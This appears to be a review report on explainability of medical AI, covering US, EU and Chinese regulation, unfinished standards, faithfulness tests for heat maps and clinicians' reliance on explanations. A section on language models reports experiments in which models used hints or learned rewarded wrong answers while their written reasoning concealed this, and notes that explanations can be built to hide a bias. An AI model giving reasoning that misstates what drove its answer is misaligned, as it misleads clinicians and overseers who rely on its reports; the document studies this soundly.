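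A company selling all three products in all five markets could reuse most of its paperwork. One file on each product's purpose, inputs, training data, test results for different patient groups and known limits would supply much of what every regulator or user needs. For China, the company should add an analysis of whether the model's main features make medical sense. For South Korea, it might need an explanation plan and a public summary of it. In France, it would also have to make the algorithm's operation explainable to users.

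The larger design decision is whether to show clinicians reasons for each output. A panel listing the main variables and any missing data would help keep the antibiotic recommender exempt in the US, and in Europe the company could offer it as support for human oversight under Article 14. In the US, the panel would bring no legal benefit for the nodule finder or the alert, and FDA might ask whether clinicians misread it. The company would probably still build a single panel, since maintaining separate versions costs money, but it might switch the panel off where it raises extra questions from regulators.

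Updates would make a single worldwide product harder to maintain. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the FDA lets companies specify certain algorithm changes in advance and make them after authorisation, while China requires them to lock a self-learning algorithm and seek approval before changing it. A hospital in Boston and one in Shanghai could soon be using different versions of the same alert. The company would then have to check its list of main variables for each version, because an explanation accurate for the old model might be wrong for the new one.

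## How is compliance checked, and what do approved products disclose?

None of the published standards or questionnaires for medical AI sets a pass mark for explanations. Companies mostly decide what users need to understand, and an assessor then judges whether that target is reasonable and whether the product meets it. Two European standards could make these checks more uniform, but both were drafts in late 2026. The public sees little of the evidence. One research team found that the published summaries of AI devices on the US market contain, on average, about a fifth of the facts it looked for.

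### Turning "sufficiently transparent" into a test

Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, observe that few regulations define a "sufficient" explanation and that most regulatory documents don't specify how to evaluate explainability or which metrics to use. They suggest this may be because AI's many uses each need their own criteria. That seems right for medicine, where clinicians' needs depend so much on what the device does.

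A company can still turn the legal phrase into a testable requirement. Suppose its program puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 60%. The company could list what a doctor must understand about the score, such as the period it covers and the patients for whom it is unreliable. It could then set a target that nine in ten doctors answer questions on these points correctly after normal training. An assessor could fail the product if too few doctors answered correctly, or if the company couldn't justify its questions or its target.

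Device companies already run similar tests to find use errors, often following IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability. FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If one doctor in ten misreads the score, a test with 15 doctors has a 79% chance of including at least one who does, but the chance falls to 26% if one in 50 misreads it. Such tests catch common misunderstandings better than rare ones, and they can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

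Notified bodies will be able to examine devices more closely once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to them. Under Annex VII, they can access the training and test data where relevant and necessary. They can demand more tests, and must run their own if the company's tests are unsatisfactory. They can also access the model if other reasonable ways of checking compliance have failed. A notified body could use these powers to check whether a heat map matches the model, but the annex does not require this.

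### The unfinished European standards

Companies that follow a formally listed standard are presumed to comply, which would remove much of this uncertainty, but the standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards, EN 18286 on quality management. It covers how a company organises its work, so a company could follow it and still sell a product whose scores doctors can't interpret.

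The standards on transparency and human oversight are more relevant to explanation. In February 2026, the drafting committee was still covering both subjects, along with logging, in a single document, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By July it had split the document into three, as Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) shows. The transparency draft is now prEN 18229-2, and the human oversight draft is prEN 18229-3.

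The transparency draft contains both requirements and guidance. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as not specific to any sector, so the draft is unlikely to specify what a radiologist needs to know about a nodule the software has marked. Companies would probably still need a medical standard or their notified body's judgement for that.

The oversight draft was open for public comment from August to 7 October 2026. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists clauses on testing for automation bias, helping people interpret outputs, and letting them disregard, override or reverse an output. Companies would also have to consider how quickly a person must react and what to do if nobody can intervene in time, which could matter for an alarm that gives an anaesthetist only seconds to respond.

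The draft has no heading about faithfulness or a score that an explanation must reach. Its clause on testing for automation bias takes up less than a page, whereas the rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, run over three pages. The automation bias clause could still require a company to run a test, but it has little room to describe how.

The quality management standard suggests how long the others may take. Its draft failed a first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, ETUC reports, but a final version was out by October. At that pace, the oversight standard could be ready well before the rules apply to devices in August 2028. But if legislators exempt devices from most of the AI Act before then, the standard would support requirements that no longer apply directly to devices.

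Outsiders have trouble following this work because the committee's projects are confidential. The draft on oversight became available when the comment period opened, but DIN, the German standards body, charges at least €105.20 for it. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters particularly to patients' groups because the standards may largely determine what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice.

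Some national authorities have issued their own advice. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical recommendations for use until the harmonised standards are approved. Companies may find these useful for planning, but following them brings no presumption of compliance.

### International guidance on explanation

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, is the international standard that deals most directly with explanation. It covers the goals different people may have for an explanation and the methods that could serve them. BSI, Britain's standards body, presents it as a practical framework for explaining decisions to the people they affect, including in healthcare. A company could use it to justify choosing counterfactuals over a heat map for a certain group of users. But it is guidance and doesn't set a minimum level of faithfulness, so an assessor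 can't use it alone to pass or fail a product.

A related standard, ISO/IEC 12792, sets out a taxonomy of the information that makes an AI system transparent. Serwano's *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792* explains that this information helps people understand how a system is developed and used, and so manage its risks. A shared taxonomy should make it easier to notice what a company has left out, but it doesn't help an assessor decide whether the reason given for a particular patient's result is true.

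### What notified bodies ask

Notified bodies have had to assess AI devices without waiting for these standards. In late 2024 their European association, Team-NB, adopted a questionnaire that German notified bodies had developed. It covers a product from its intended purpose through data collection, model development and validation to monitoring after sale. Assessors use it to find out what the company decided, why, and what records it kept.

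The questionnaire has no legal force and sets no metric or threshold for explanations. A company might answer a question about interpretability by describing SHAP charts, by showing that doctors understood the output in a usability test, or by arguing that its product needs no explanation. The assessor decides whether the answer is good enough. Two notified bodies could reasonably disagree, and companies can choose which one to apply to.

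Notified bodies consider a device that keeps learning during use certifiable only if the manufacturer ensures that it stays within the limits of its validation. Staying within those limits also keeps any evidence about the device's explanations valid for longer.

### Choosing an explanation for an intensive-care tool

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, tried to derive a specific explanation from the AI Act's requirements. Their case is a tool under development for intensive-care coordinators, who must decide whom to move to another ward when beds run out. A neural network predicts how much longer each patient will need intensive care and the patient's risks of death and readmission, but it doesn't recommend whom to move.

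The team included AI Act experts, one of them a former appeals court judge, as well as engineers from the company building the tool. They interviewed clinicians and followed one on a ward round, then used the findings to narrow down the methods:

- Clinicians decide about one patient at a time, so the explanation should be local.
- The network is too complex to read, so the explanation has to be post-hoc.
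- The company expects to retrain the model and may change its structure, so the method must work with different networks.

This left several candidates, including SHAP and LIME. The paper's example is a SHAP heat map showing how the five most important inputs affected the predicted stay over 14 hours. Red marks readings that lengthened the predicted stay, and green marks those that shortened it.

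Hummel and colleagues argue that such a display could reduce the risk of clinicians relying on the tool uncritically, which is relevant to risk management under Article 9 of the AI Act. They argue that it could also help clinicians interpret the output under Article 13 and oversee the system under Article 14. The approach is useful because it ties each design choice to a user need that an assessor can question. For example, if coordinators rarely look at single patients, the case for a local explanation is weaker.

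However, the paper doesn't show that the heat map achieves any of this. Hummel and colleagues propose using measures such as faithfulness and complexity to choose between methods, but they report no scores for those methods and no test of whether clinicians read the colours correctly. Choosing the most faithful method wouldn't ensure that it is faithful enough, since the AI Act sets no threshold.

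Their legal analysis also shows that who checks compliance depends on how the tool is classified. They consider it unclear whether the tool is a medical device, but conclude that it wouldn't need review by a notified body even if it were. They treat it as high-risk under Annex III instead, because it affects access to healthcare services, so the company would assess its own compliance. Their conclusion about the notified body is doubtful. If the tool is a device, the MDR's Rule 11 probably puts it in at least class IIa, because moving a patient out of intensive care looks like a treatment decision. A notified body would then have to review the evidence.

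### The case for checking the data instead

In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025) are much more sceptical about using explanation methods to demonstrate compliance. They consider neural networks that manufacturers use to inspect class III devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, for defects on the production line. They assume that this software would count as high-risk under the AI Act, though neither the MDR nor the AI standards mention it explicitly.

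Manufacturers already have a clear way to test whether such a system finds defects. One common formula gives the number of defective items it must catch without a single miss:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

Here *R* is the required detection rate and *C* is how confident the company must be that the system achieves it. For high-risk inspections, typical values are 99% for *R* and 95% for *C*. The formula gives 298.07, so the system must catch 299 defective items in a row. If its true detection rate were below 99%, it would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all.

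Heat maps have no equivalent test because there is no agreed standard for what makes one correct. Zanon Diaz and colleagues point out that methods such as SHAP, LIME and heat maps depend heavily on the model and task, and lack standard benchmarks. People's interpretations of the results are also subjective and hard to reproduce. The methods may help engineers investigate a fault, but Zanon Diaz and colleagues consider them too immature for regulatory use.

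Zanon Diaz and colleagues note that under the AI quality standard EN ISO/IEC 25059, companies "should" use explainability tools, and they expect this recommendation to become effectively mandatory for high-risk uses. A company might then have to supply a tool that it can't validate.

As an alternative, they propose keeping a full record of the data and the model. The company would document how it collected and labelled images, including disagreements between labellers, and keep every version of the dataset. Before relying on the system, the company would run it for two or three months with its outputs hidden and compare those outputs with human inspections. After launch, the company would watch for changes in the images that might make the model less accurate.

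These checks are easier to audit than a heat map, and hospitals could use several of them for clinical software, but they provide transparency rather than explainability. A factory can set aside a doubtful heart valve and reinspect it, while a doctor with a doubtful sepsis score may have to treat the patient immediately. The conclusion also comes from a literature review and expert consultation, not an experiment. It is stronger evidence that assessors lack an agreed test than that explanations are useless to clinicians.

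### What assessors see and what the public can read

In the United States, the FDA can see the full application, including test reports and descriptions of the algorithm. For most devices, the public gets only a summary that the company wrote. Companies using the usual route to market can replace the summary with a promise to provide safety and effectiveness information on request. Hospitals also receive the labelling, which may contain more information than the public summary.

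The EU publishes less about the evidence for most AI devices. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so most software in classes IIa and IIb doesn't need one. The technical file stays with the manufacturer, the notified body and the authorities. The AI Act will require providers of Annex III systems to briefly describe the inputs and operating logic in an EU database, but this doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

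Researchers have therefore had to rely on public material. Three 2025 papers examined the American summaries: *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues), and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues). For CE-marked products, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues looked for published studies (*Artificial intelligence in radiology*, 2025), and Fehr, Citro and colleagues scored public documentation (*A trustworthy AI reality-check*, 2024).

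| Study | Sample | What the researchers scored or counted | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating transparency* (2025) | 1,012 FDA-reviewed devices, up to December 2024 | A 17-point score for facts about the model, its data and its performance | Average of 3.3 points; more than half reported no performance metric |
| Windecker and colleagues (2025) | 903 devices on FDA's list in August 2024 | Clinical studies, their design and their patients | 55.9% reported a clinical performance study; 24.1% stated that there was none |
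| Lin and colleagues (2025) | 691 devices cleared by July 2023 | Study design, sample sizes, patients and safety | 46.7% gave no study design; 95.5% gave no demographic information |
| Antonissen and colleagues (2025) | 173 CE-marked radiology products available in 2023 | Peer-reviewed papers, on a six-level scale from technical performance to effects on society | 66% had at least one paper; 31% had evidence of effects beyond accuracy |
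| Fehr and colleagues (2024) | 14 CE-marked radiology products in class IIa | Answers in public documents to questions about trustworthy AI | Scores from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1% |

All the American studies show that the summaries leave out a lot, but the percentages depend on how researchers count. Windecker and colleagues found sex-specific data for 28.7% of the devices that reported a clinical study, or about 16% of all the devices. Lin and colleagues found demographic information for only 4.5%. The samples cover different periods, and "demographic information" can mean a single figure or a full breakdown of the patients.

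Voluntary principles seem to have helped only a little. *Evaluating transparency* found that scores were 0.88 points higher, out of 17, after the American, Canadian and British regulators published their good practice principles in 2021. That is a small gain, and the principles may not have caused it, since the types of device and the companies' habits may also have changed.

The share of CE-marked radiology products with a peer-reviewed paper rose from 36% of 100 products in 2020 to 66% of the larger 2023 group, but only 45% of the papers in the later review were independent of the vendor. Fehr and colleagues found particularly large gaps in information about training data, ethical considerations and the limits of safe use. Their median may not apply to CE-marked AI in general because they studied 14 products from one specialty. Their finding on limits of use is still worrying, because clinicians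 need that information whether or not the software explains its outputs.

These studies mostly measure transparency, so a high score doesn't mean a device explains its results. Sometimes the rules limit what a product can show. Section 892.2080 of FDA's regulations, on software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, covers only products that don't mark or highlight a location on the original image. A missing heat map in one of these summaries therefore doesn't mean the company is hiding something.

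A fact missing from a public summary may still be in the confidential application, so a low score doesn't show that FDA lacked the information, that the device is unsafe or that its users can't interpret it. A long list of papers also doesn't show that a notified body checked whether the product's explanations were faithful. To find out, researchers would need to compare the public documents with the confidential files and the instructions that hospitals receive.

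## Do the explanations describe what the model actually does?

Post-hoc explanations often describe a model only in part, and a few barely depend on it. Some popular heat maps look much the same after researchers replace everything the model has learned with random numbers, and language models' explanations often leave out what changed their answer. But explanation methods have also exposed serious faults in medical AI systems that had scored well on accuracy. They seem better at raising suspicion about a model than at showing that it is sound.

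### How researchers test faithfulness

Nobody can look up the true reasons for a neural network's output, so researchers have to test explanations indirectly. The simplest test is to remove or change whatever the explanation ranks as important and see how much the output changes. Suppose a program puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 60%, and its explanation ranks lactate first and age last. If a normal lactate reading would cut the score to 25%, while a different age would only move it to 58%, the ranking looks right. *Weak Localization of Radiographic Manifestations in Pulmonary Tuberculosis from Chest X-ray* describes a version of this test for scans, in which researchers cover one area after another with a grey square and measure how far the score falls.

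Deletion tests can mislead. An X-ray with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall just because the image is strange. And if either of two signs is enough for a diagnosis, deleting one changes nothing, even if the model used both. Researchers can avoid the first problem by retraining the model without the features in question, but then they are testing a different model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds that people who rely on explanations often have no access to the model anyway.

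Another test replaces the model's weights, the numbers set during training, with random ones. This erases everything the model learned, so a faithful explanation should change completely.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut, for example by stamping a small letter on every training X-ray that shows pneumonia and on no others. If adding the letter to a healthy patient's X-ray then makes the model predict pneumonia, they know the model relies on the letter, and a faithful heat map has to highlight it. This comes closest to a test with a known answer, but a method that highlights a stamped letter might still miss a subtler shortcut.

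The last common test compares a heat map with an expert's outline of the disease. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here *A* is the area that the heat map highlights and *B* is the area inside the expert's outline. Suppose a radiologist outlines a nodule of 400 pixels, and the heat map highlights 900 pixels, 300 of them inside the outline. Together the two areas cover 400 + 900 − 300 = 1,000 pixels, so the IoU is 300/1,000, or 0.3. A perfect match would score 1. The heat map covers three quarters of the nodule but scores badly because two thirds of what it highlights is healthy lung.

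IoU doesn't directly measure faithfulness. If the model ignores the nodule and relies on a stamped letter, a faithful heat map will highlight the letter and score zero.

### Heat maps of models that know nothing

The randomisation test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They randomised the layers of networks that classify photographs, clothes and handwritten digits, one after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost unchanged maps even when the whole network was random. Their maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in any picture and needs no training.

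In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, so the networks could only memorise which label went with which picture. The networks got over 95% of the training pictures right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. The medical equivalent would be a heat map that traces a tumour even though the model was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

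People can't reliably spot this problem by eye. After several of a model's layers were randomized, a method called integrated gradients still produced an image in which the shape of a bird was visible. But its results for which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it no longer matched the earlier ones.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. On pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore work on another, so a developer would need to run the test on the actual product.

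More recent designs can pass the weight-randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier built to be interpretable, whose heat maps changed a great deal when its developers randomised the weights. But the older methods are still used. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of medical imaging, describes a COVID-19 model whose developers validated its results with Guided Grad-CAM, one of the two methods that failed the test in 2018.

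### Heat maps against radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known medical comparison in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They applied seven heat-map methods to networks that detect 10 findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for each finding. A separate group of radiologists also outlined the findings, to show how closely experts agree with each other. The main comparison left out cases that the network had missed, so those didn't count against the heat maps.

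Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but its average IoU was still 26.6% lower than the radiologists'. Saporta and colleagues also used the hit rate, a more lenient measure based only on whether the brightest point falls inside the reference outline, and Grad-CAM's was 29.4% lower. The gap in IoU was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM did worst on small or oddly shaped findings, probably in part because it produces a grid of only 14 by 14 squares, which software then stretches over an image about 2,000 pixels wide.

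A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its heat maps will point to the right place. The network scored 0.969 at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the brightest point on the heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. However, Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, and the radiologists' own best average was only 0.72, because experts disagree about where a disease ends.

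Saporta and colleagues caution that the outlines alone can't show why a heat map is in the wrong place. The method may misdescribe a good model, or it may correctly describe a model that relies on the wrong part of the image. The first error might lead a hospital to reject a sound product, while in the second case the heat map reveals a real problem with the model.

Later studies report better matches. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM reached an average IoU of 0.72 on 912 CT images. The few lesions it missed or barely highlighted were mostly very small or faint, but the result covers only one model and one disease. For the chest X-ray model *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps at 4.39 out of 5 on average, though in 9% they saw signs that the model was attending to something irrelevant, such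 as a mark on the image. All 100 heat maps came from correct predictions, so the ratings don't show what the maps look like when the model is wrong. A plausible heat map also may not reflect how the model reached its prediction.

### Methods that disagree about the same output

If two explanation methods give different reasons for the same output, a doctor has to know which to believe. Krishna and colleagues measured how often this happens, in part by calculating the share of top features that two methods have in common. For example, if SHAP's top three features for a sepsis score are lactate, blood pressure and age, and LIME's are lactate, breathing rate and age, the methods share two of three, which gives an agreement of 0.67.

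One study compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on models for criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. None of the data were medical. For the criminal records, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time. For photographs, however, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top regions.

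Practitioners had no good way to settle these disagreements. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often come across them. In 86% of responses to a later survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. A gradient measures how a tiny change in an input would affect the model's output, while SHAP compares the output with and without that input. If a patient's lactate is so high that a slightly lower reading would make no difference, lactate has a gradient near zero but may still have the largest SHAP value. Both results are true of the model, but a doctor who sees only a ranked list can't tell which measure it uses.

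Agreement between explanations doesn't prove that they describe what the model actually does. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how developers can control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. A company could therefore submit two explanation charts that match because it trained the model to make them match.

### Faults that explanations have exposed

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) provides the best evidence in favour of explanation methods. Early in the pandemic, researchers reported very accurate AI for finding COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt this kind of model from similar data. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came mostly from scientific papers and websites, while over 112,000 without it came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore do well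 just by recognising where an X-ray came from.

The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain, and heat maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. To test whether the model relied on the side markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between X-rays with and without COVID-19. The model's estimates moved in the direction the heat maps implied, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

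That experiment is more convincing than the heat maps, but without them the researchers might not have known which part of the image to swap. Testing in another hospital might not have been enough to reveal the shortcuts, because some, such as how the patient was positioned, also helped the model on the Spanish data. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* later found a similar mixture, with heat maps that highlighted both diseased lung and heart-monitor wires.

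When a model relies on a letter in the corner of an X-ray, the heat map makes the shortcut easy to recognise. If the model had instead relied on the brightness that one scanner gives to the lungs, the heat map would have highlighted the lungs and looked normal. Skin photographs routinely have this problem because colour and texture overlap with the lesion.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues) used counterfactual images to audit five skin-lesion classifiers, including two smartphone apps. An image generator altered each photograph until the classifier switched its answer from benign to melanoma, or the reverse. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these images and noted the differences, without knowing which ones the classifier had labeled malignant.

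The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But the classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which a phone's camera settings could change.

Counterfactual images have an advantage over heat maps, because anyone with the model can run it on the altered image and confirm that the answer changes. They are still hard to interpret if several things change at once. They are also becoming more realistic, and in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones. That should make the differences easier for doctors to read, but it doesn't show which difference affected the classifier's answer.

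Outsiders can only do such audits if they can get the model. The developers of several other skin-lesion classifiers declined to share theirs.

### What language models leave out

Language models can write out steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Medical researchers often treat these steps as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 recent papers that used the technique. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or safety argument depended on the steps being a true account of how the model reached its answer.

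In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how often a model's written reasoning mentions information that influenced its answer. Its researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. In cases where the model used the hint, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity.

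Anthropic also trained Claude to make more use of its reasoning on hard maths and coding problems. The share of honest chains of reasoning rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this over 99% of the time, but in most test settings their reasoning disclosed it in under 2% of cases. When asked what increases the risk of cancer, for example, one model wrote a long argument for the hinted answer, fish.

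These tests were artificial, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed to reason in writing. On harder problems, models may rely more on the written steps, which would make the real reason harder to leave out. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) and the earlier tests that *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews also suggest that models that reason at length give more faithful explanations than those that don't, but their explanations are still not fully faithful.

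In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When a hint pointed to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer between 74% and 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases, but followed it about as often as the others.

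This matters in hospitals because medical records contain many hints. A referral letter might suggest the wrong diagnosis, and a model could adopt it and then justify it with a textbook argument from the patient's symptoms. A doctor who read the argument would think the software had reached the diagnosis independently of the letter. However, the experiment used only blunt hints like "the correct answer is option B", so it doesn't show how often a referral letter would have this effect.

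Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model to quote the part of the question that each step relied on, then removed the quoted parts one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They take this as a sign that the stated reasons often weren't the real ones, but it is weaker evidence than the hints. Exam questions usually contain several clues to one diagnosis, so a model could use all of them and still answer correctly when any one is removed.

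They also report that removals turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than right answers wrong. But ChatGPT had given only eight wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

Some researchers think a written rationale can be useful even if it is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that recalls a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data but justifies it with textbook medicine. The doctor can still check whether the symptoms are in the record and whether they support the diagnosis. That seems right, but the doctor is checking an argument for the diagnosis, much as they would check a colleague's. This check wouldn't reveal, for example, if the model tended to copy whatever the referral letter says.

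### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research examines a network's internal activity, rather than its words, to try to find out what it computes. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. Inside the model, researchers found one process that estimated the answer's rough size from memorised patterns, alongside others that did the addition. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. In another case, the researchers saw a model work backwards from a hinted answer while it wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation.

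This gives researchers something to compare a written rationale with, which is real progress. But the most detailed methods need a great deal of computing, scale poorly to the largest models, and produce results that even experts find hard to read. Developers can also train language models with far fewer internal connections, which makes the remaining ones easier to trace. Such a model would have to be much larger to match an ordinary model's abilities, though, and Barez and colleagues consider this impractical for now. A hospital can't yet buy a language model with a reliable check on each rationale.

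### What a regulator can infer from a submitted explanation

A regulator can learn more from an explanation that looks suspicious than from one that looks normal. Suppose that 20 of 100 scan-reading programs rely on a shortcut, and that heat maps look suspicious for 40% of those programs and, by mistake, for 10% of the 80 sound ones. Eight programs of each kind would then have suspicious heat maps, so a suspicious heat map should raise the chance of a shortcut from 20% to 50%. A normal-looking one would lower it only to 14%, since 12 of the 84 programs with normal-looking heat maps would still rely on a shortcut. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for products on the market.

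A suspicious heat map is therefore a good reason to investigate, ideally by altering the input as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers. A reassuring heat map is much weaker evidence, especially if the company chose which examples to submit. An assessor could ask for a random sample that includes the model's mistakes, and for the results of randomisation and planted-shortcut tests on the version for sale. If the heat maps hardly change when the model's weights are randomised, the assessor can disregard them as evidence of what the model learned.

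Even good test results wouldn't rule out deception, because a developer can build a model whose explanations hide a bias, such as one based on race. An assessor with access to the model could look for such a bias without relying on the company's explanations, by changing the patient's characteristics and seeing whether the output changes.

The assessor can check a language model's written rationale for medical errors but shouldn't treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. A more informative test would be to put a wrong diagnosis in the referral letter and count how often the model repeats it, and how often its rationale cites the letter as the source.

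## Do explanations help clinicians catch AI errors?

The evidence so far suggests that explanations usually do not help clinicians catch AI errors. Clinicians who see an explanation tend to trust the AI more and feel surer of their own diagnosis, and in some experiments they are slightly more accurate on average. But few studies have tested whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice, and their results are mixed at best.

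### What an explanation has to change

An explanation makes care safer if it leads clinicians to follow the AI more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that clinicians also do worse when they distrust good advice, so an explanation that put them off the AI entirely would not make care safer.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measure two behaviours separately. Among physicians who first answered wrongly, they measure the share who switched to the AI's correct answer. Among those who first answered correctly, they measure the share who kept their answer when the AI gave a wrong one. Ideally, both figures would be 100%. If physicians had severe automation bias, the second would be close to 0%.

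Average accuracy mixes these behaviours together. Suppose that clinicians using an AI without explanations make the right diagnosis for 85% of patients when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. With explanations, the figures become 90% and 25%. The overall effect then depends on how often the AI is wrong:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong | Overall, if the AI errs in 10% of cases | Overall, if it errs in 40% |
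|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 85% | 40% | 80.5% | 67% |
| With explanations | 90% | 25% | 83.5% | 64% |

More generally, if explanations add *g* points of accuracy when the AI is right and cost *l* points when it is wrong, and the AI errs in a share *e* of cases, then:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-e)\,g - e\,l$$

Here *g* is 5 and *l* is 15, so explanations raise average accuracy only if the AI errs in fewer than 5/(5 + 15), or 25%, of cases.

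Explanations can make clinicians more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's errors. For example, an AI might be wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. Without explanations, clinicians might misdiagnose 60 of those 100 patients and 135 of the other 900, for a total of 195. With explanations, they might misdiagnose 75 of the 100 and 90 of the 900, for a total of 165. Whether the explanations make patients safer overall depends on which mistakes do more harm.

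An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and report those cases separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but participants saw only correct advice. Comparing explained AI advice with no AI isn't enough either, because the advice alone might account for the whole gain. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes how to avoid this problem by revealing the prediction and the explanation in separate stages.

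### When a language model gives its reasons

Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested CORA, a language model system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on dermatology, then saw CORA's answer and citations and could change their answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

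The citations seemed to help physicians when CORA was right and mislead them when it was wrong. Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's correct one 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong, physicians who started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 if they didn't.

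Those last figures rest on 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been the most tempting ones. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. Still, the result is troubling, because a citation should be easy to check. The physicians had the text in front of them with the relevant sentences highlighted, yet they could apparently mistake a passage about the right disease for proof of the wrong answer.

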